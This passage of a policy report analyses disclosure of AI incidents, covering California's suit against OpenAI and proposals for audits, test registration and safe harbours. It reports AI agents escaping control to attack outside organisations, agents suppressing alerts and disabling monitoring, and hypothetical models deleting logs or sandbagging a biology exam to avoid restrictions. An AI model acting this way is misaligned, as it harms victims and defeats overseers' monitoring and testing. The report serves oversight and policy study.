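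OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. The company also said it had cooperated with Bonta's office and would continue to.

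Both sides could be right about the facts. OpenAI published an unusual amount about the Hugging Face attack, but it may still have given the state little about the other incidents. Forty-seven days is a short time to collect and review documents on dozens of incidents, so an incomplete answer is weak evidence of obstruction. A list of the incidents with dates and one-line descriptions should have taken much less time, especially since OpenAI had already counted them. The state's accusation, which no court has tested yet, would be much stronger if the company refused to provide even that list.

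The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation against each of the two OpenAI entities, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total for both entities would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it tests models. The lawsuit matters more for disclosure, because the state can now request documents under a judge's supervision.

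Pusateri also complained that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had found. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The public has no comparable total for Anthropic, Google or Meta, so OpenAI's 80 incidents don't show that its agents are harder to control than theirs.

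### Congress, federal agencies and nonprofit groups

Congress has brought out information about the industry as a whole. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or rely on written instructions to restrain them. This helps explain why several developers had similar accidents, which reports on single incidents can't easily do. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

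On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. If so, the agency investigated the developers for about two months without the public knowing.

Nonprofit groups have no power to investigate, so the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the three other groups that sued five developers on 12 November cite reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cyberattacks and similar events. The last figure is far higher than the 80 incidents in California's complaint, partly because it covers several companies and perhaps because it includes milder events. Nobody outside the developers can tell how much each factor contributes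 to the difference.

If the nonprofits' case goes ahead, they could request documents from five developers at once, and a court could see how each developer defines and counts a loss of control. The case may not get that far, because California lets private plaintiffs sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property as a result of the conduct they complain about. An attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss.

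Their complaint also quotes an amended filing, dated 10 November, in which Anthropic described its main risks to investors, as companies must do before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. Lawyers tend to write such warnings broadly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence of what Anthropic has found in its tests. But investors can sue over a misleading filing, which gives a listed company another reason not to leave out a serious incident.

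### Would the developers have published anyway?

The voluntary reports contained by far the most detail, but OpenAI published them only after the victim, Hugging Face, had announced the attack. Hugging Face had a record of thousands of the agents' actions and would probably have traced them to OpenAI eventually. Once OpenAI knew that, it was in its own interest to publish an early and full account.

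The threat of legal action probably mattered less at first. OpenAI promised on 21 July to share more when its investigation was complete, and by 29 July it was working with METR and Redwood on an outside assessment. The attorneys general's known demands all came later: the coalition's letter in early August, Alabama's subpoena later that month and California's at the end of September. This order suggests that exposure by the victim was the more immediate cause, but it doesn't rule out legal pressure, because OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen the demands in July.

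OpenAI's conduct before the exposure is harder to interpret. Its staff saw agents on the internet in late May and dealt with the outage in early July, but the company announced neither. It may have preferred to keep quiet, or the leaders who handled the outage may not have realised there was anything to announce, because they didn't understand what the agents had been doing.

Some later disclosures did not depend on a victim. OpenAI announced the chatbot episode five days after it happened. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. By then several states were investigating the company, so these disclosures can't show what it would have published if it had not been under investigation.

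Anthropic announced its three breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, when every developer had a reason to search its own records. If none of the three affected organisations was about to name Anthropic, this is the year's best example of a developer volunteering news of real harm. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them was about to do so.

Bonta used OpenAI's reports on disabled monitoring and on supervising capable models as evidence against the company. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. But Bonta also accused OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem, and that accusation would have been harder to make against a company that had already published all its incidents.

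By November OpenAI had strong reasons to be open. Its victim had exposed the attack, several states were investigating, and the company had already published a detailed report despite the embarrassment. Yet by the state's count it had made only 27 of its incidents public, and the public first learned the total from a lawsuit. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold details of some of the others, such as an unfinished review or an affected organisation that had not yet fixed a flaw, but those reasons don't explain why it had not disclosed the total.

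## Proposals for getting findings out without discouraging research

California could reveal that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times only because OpenAI had been counting. A rule that requires companies to disclose such counts works only while they keep counting, and a badly designed rule gives them a reason to stop. Some current proposals would therefore require companies to look for dangers, while others are meant to reduce the disadvantages of reporting what they find.

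### Requiring tests as well as disclosure

A firm that must publish bad results may prefer not to test, as the economic models showed, but the law can remove that choice by requiring tests. The United States already does this for new drugs, which companies cannot sell without running trials. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but lets them decide what an assessment involves.

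In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended that the state set minimum safety standards for large developers. Licensed outside organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and keep assessing the models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Regulators can require only the tests they have thought of, and those tests quickly become outdated. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish scores on two tests of research and programming skill, but concede that the best models may soon score too high for either test to distinguish between them. A legislature that named such tests in a statute might have to amend it almost immediately. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the details and expect it to stop requiring reports on kinds of events that officials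 already understand.

### Reports that do not wait for harm

Under the current state laws, a developer has to report an incident only if it caused harm or meets a definition of deception that is hard to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on how much an event is likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks. That standard would cover signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, as well as unexpected events and security failures. It would clearly cover the hypothetical case of the model that deleted its logs.

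These proposals would keep the burden low by asking for little at first. A company in the middle of an emergency could send a brief notice, then a full account once it had solved the problem or an official asked for one. There is a precedent in aviation, where American aircraft operators must notify accident investigators of an in-flight fire or a flight control failure even if everyone lands safely.

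A short form saves the company time, but officials still have to read the reports. Language models do unexpected things every day, so a rule that requires companies to report surprising findings could overwhelm the agency with trivial reports, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. The agency would need the power to narrow what must be reported as it learned which reports were useful.

Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports over reports tied to a model's release. A release deadline gives a company a reason to rush its assessment, and no report is due for a model that the company never releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its models internally. When little has changed, the company could mostly reaffirm the previous report.

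A quarterly report is too slow to serve as a warning. One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent on the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report due at the end of the quarter might have reached officials only days before the attack, and one due later would have come too late. Periodic reports are better suited to tracking gradual changes, such as changes in how long agents work without supervision.

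### Deciding who sees which details

Drug companies publish their trial plans and the harms to patients, but not the recipe for the drug. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI with a four-level scale. The last column of the table applies each level to an invented case in which a safeguard against hacking requests failed a test.

| Level | What the researcher releases | The failed safeguard |
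|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, test procedure and results | Anyone can repeat the attack |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without the dangerous parts, and with a reason for each omission | Everyone learns how often the safeguard failed, but not which prompts defeated it |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | An outside team repeats the attack and confirms the result |
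| L3: delayed release | The fact that the material exists and the reason for holding it back, with the rest to follow | Everyone learns that there is a restricted finding, and reads it after the repair |

A company that picked its own level could use L3 to hide embarrassing results. Navaie therefore gives the decision to a committee that includes a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. The committee must record who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the misuse would be, and whether redaction would be enough. It also sets a date or condition for reconsidering the level. A public log lists the committee members and the kinds of material they withheld. Anyone can challenge an entry, and a second committee, with at least half its members new, then decides.

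The log would deal with the problem that Dye identified, because a company with a restricted finding could no longer appear to have found nothing. But Navaie's code is a proposal for researchers, journals and funders, and it has no legal force. The log would also not show any finding that a company never sent to the committee.

Charnock and colleagues propose what to report about models used inside a company. Their table of disclosures covers the models' capabilities, the work they do, the safety measures around them and the rules for staff. Because a long questionnaire is costly, they pick out four questions to answer first:

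1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees one?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

A company could answer the first, third and fourth questions by describing its procedures. Only the second requires it to report a finding, such as a sudden jump in hacking ability. Outsiders would learn a good deal from the four answers about how carefully a company works, but the answers would not have revealed OpenAI's 80 incidents.

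The full table includes more sensitive facts, such as how much computing power the internal models use. Charnock and colleagues worry that a rival that saw this number rise might speed up its own AI research. If even a rough public summary would reveal too much, they would have developers give the figure to regulators or evaluators instead. They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify any of these reports without access to the models.

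### Auditors who can read the records

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving that access to independent auditors. They would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, and could inspect training processes, read records of safety decisions and interview staff. They would also judge whether the company's practices were good enough, whereas the Illinois audit will mainly check whether a company followed the law and its own framework.

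Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to trust the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and nobody yet knows how to do a level 3 or 4 audit. Even a good audit in the next few years will therefore depend partly on the company's honesty.

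The proposal would still be an improvement, because independent checks appear to be rare. Navaie reviewed ten papers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and found no case where someone outside the team had tested the main claim. With only ten papers and one person judging them, the true share of papers with such a test could be as high as 28%.

Financial auditing is the usual precedent, but it has a weakness, because companies choose and pay their auditors. After accounting scandals, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, as quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,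 Anthropic releases*.

California has started to build such a system with two recent laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. The governor's office calls these the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The November recommendations would go further by making audits compulsory and letting the state revoke an auditor's licence. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove much of the pressure Saurous described.

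Brundage and colleagues propose publishing only a summary or redacted version of the report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator. They also want each conclusion to expire when the facts behind it change. Otherwise readers may rely on a review of a model that the company has already replaced, which could have happened with METR's review of Anthropic's research risks.

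### Registering tests before running them

Drug companies have to register a trial before they know its outcome, and AI developers could do the same with important safety tests. Under Navaie's code, researchers should register their plans when a result will influence later research or a decision to release a model, but they need not register early exploratory work.

A useful entry would state the model version, the number of runs, the result that would count as dangerous, and a deadline for reporting. If the deadline passed without a report, anyone could see that a result was missing.

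Registration is harder to enforce for AI tests than for drug trials. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so a company can't easily run it in secret first. An AI developer can run a test overnight, see the result, and then register only the tests it expects to pass. To detect this, an auditor with access to the developer's computing records would have to compare them with the register.

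A public entry could also reveal an unreleased model to rivals, and future models might learn about the test from their training data. A company could avoid both problems by publishing only a *hash*, a short code computed from the plan. An altered plan would produce a different code, so when the company later released the plan, readers could confirm that it was the original. Until then, they could at least count the hashes.

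### Safe harbours and the lesson from aviation

Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that Bommasani and colleagues used aviation as one model for reporting AI incidents. The best-known aviation scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, followed a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake there six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

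The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such close calls in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over. Pilots send most of the reports, but air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can file too.

People who report to NASA get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it will still waive the fine or suspension for someone who reported within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the person's first in five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

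NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read each report and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove other identifying details, including the airline. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year. It issues warnings about urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymised reports in a database that anyone can search.

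Aviation's reporting scheme produces lessons because people admit mistakes that nobody else noticed, but its reliance on these admissions also means it can't hold anyone to account. A passenger cannot look up which airline has the most close calls, and even a researcher with the whole database cannot calculate how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary. Aviation gets its accountability from accident investigators, who have separate legal powers and name the airline in their published findings. The AI industry has no equivalent investigator, so a safe harbour alone would leave the public without that accountability.

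The FAA's waiver protects individuals who make mistakes, whereas many AI proposals would protect the company. Kolt and colleagues suggest shielding developers from liability for what they report, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. They also suggest that developers who join a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, which they would recover gradually by participating in good faith. Because a company decides how much to spend on supervising its agents, a broad pardon could reward it for spending too little. A narrower pardon could reduce the government's fine for companies that report promptly but still let victims sue. The EPA's chemical amnesty suggests that limiting penalties can produce many reports, though companies that expect another amnesty may wait for it.

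Anonymity is a harder problem. Hundreds of thousands of American pilots could have written a given report to NASA, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If an agency announced that one of six developers had lost control of an agent, the other five would know that the agent was not theirs, and any distinctive detail would identify the developer to everyone else. The agency could safely publish general lessons, such as a common flaw in test environments, but it could hardly do the same with an account of a single incident.

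An individual engineer could hide from the public more easily, because the large developers employ thousands of people. But if only eight people saw the deleted logs, their managers would have a short list of suspects, so an anonymous channel would still need strong protection against retaliation.

### One finding under two designs

Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model will deliberately do badly on a biology exam after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. The developer has set a limit of 1% of runs, and the model does this in 12 of 400, or 3%.

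| What outsiders learn | Anonymous reporting, as in aviation | A registered test with tiered disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a result exists | Only if someone reports it | Yes, because the register shows a result is due |
| Whose model it was | No | Yes |
| Detail | That a model deliberately failed a biology test, and how the testers noticed | The rate of 3% and the limit of 1%, but not the prompts |
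| Timing | As soon as the agency has removed the names | By the deadline in the register |
| Who can check | Nobody outside the agency | Vetted testers with access to the model |

A rival's safety team mainly needs to know what to look for, so it would learn almost as much from the anonymous report as from the registered result. A customer choosing between two developers, or an attorney general checking a company's advertising, would need the registered result because the anonymous report would be of no use to them.

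If an engineer notices the behaviour while reading logs rather than in a planned test, the register will have no entry for it, and only a report can bring the finding out. A register can also discourage research. A developer that expects its name beside a bad result has a reason not to register the test at all, so a register needs to come with a duty to test.

### What California and OpenAI would make public

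Newsom ordered the California recommendations in September 2026, after the agent attacks, and released them on 18 November. They revive some ideas from SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed a different bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the request as a reversal of opposition to SB 53 that year. In 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of California's rules.

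The table separates what the state would receive from what anyone could read.

| Proposal | What the state would receive | What the public would receive |
|---|---|---|
| California: report any loss of control, usually within 48 hours | Every incident, whether or not it caused harm | Probably only the anonymised annual report that SB 53 already requires |
| California: compulsory independent assessment | The evaluators' unredacted findings | No automatic publication of the findings |
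| California: disclose how much computing power goes to automating AI research | A breakdown every quarter | Unsettled |
| California: emergency shutdown power | Evidence of the danger, then an investigation by Cal OES | Updated safety guidance, and court filings if the developer challenges the order |
| OpenAI: monitor models in training and testing | Incidents that meet the reporting rules | Nothing directly |

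Under California's plan, the state would learn far more than it does under SB 53, and sooner. The public would gain much less new information, although the plan also calls for state transparency standards, which legislators could use to require publication. For example, they could require the developer's name and the number of incidents to be published while keeping an evaluator's technical findings confidential.

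OpenAI's amendment would create records that a court could later demand, but it would not release them. It covers attacks on outsiders, so it might not apply to a model that deletes logs on its own developer's server.

The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report on the company's behalf. He had written the Carnegie study of SB 53 with Ziosi and others. CalMatters reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

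None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues for the plan but warns that a law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Legislators could bring that date forward with a two-thirds vote or in a special session. He also warns that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth.

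### The case for leaving disclosure voluntary

When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it "risks squeezing out startups" and could lead to 50 different sets of state rules, as Fortune (2025) reported. The worry about startups is weak, since the law spares small companies most of its duties. The worry about differing state rules is stronger now that New York and Illinois have passed their own versions.

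A better argument for voluntary disclosure is that companies explain more when they choose to. OpenAI published 37 pages about the Hugging Face attack, while California's incident form has four items. A lawyer filling in a compulsory form has good reason to write as little as the law allows. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may treat any standard as a maximum, and that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely.

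These are reasons to leave long explanations and exploratory research to the companies, but they are weaker reasons to let a company decide whether to disclose that an incident happened. If a one-line notice were compulsory, OpenAI could still publish another 37 pages, and readers could see which incidents the company had not yet explained.

The federal government has mainly tried to limit state AI laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against these laws also called for national standards, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Trump argued that heavy state regulation was stifling the industry. National standards could include a duty to report, but in September 2026 Trump still wanted to speed up AI development and called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters.

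Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws soon. He expects companies to fight California's plan in court instead, by arguing that it compels speech, regulates conduct outside the state or lets officials shut down a model without due process. The due process argument applies mainly to the shutdown power, so the reporting duties could remain in force even if a court struck down that power.
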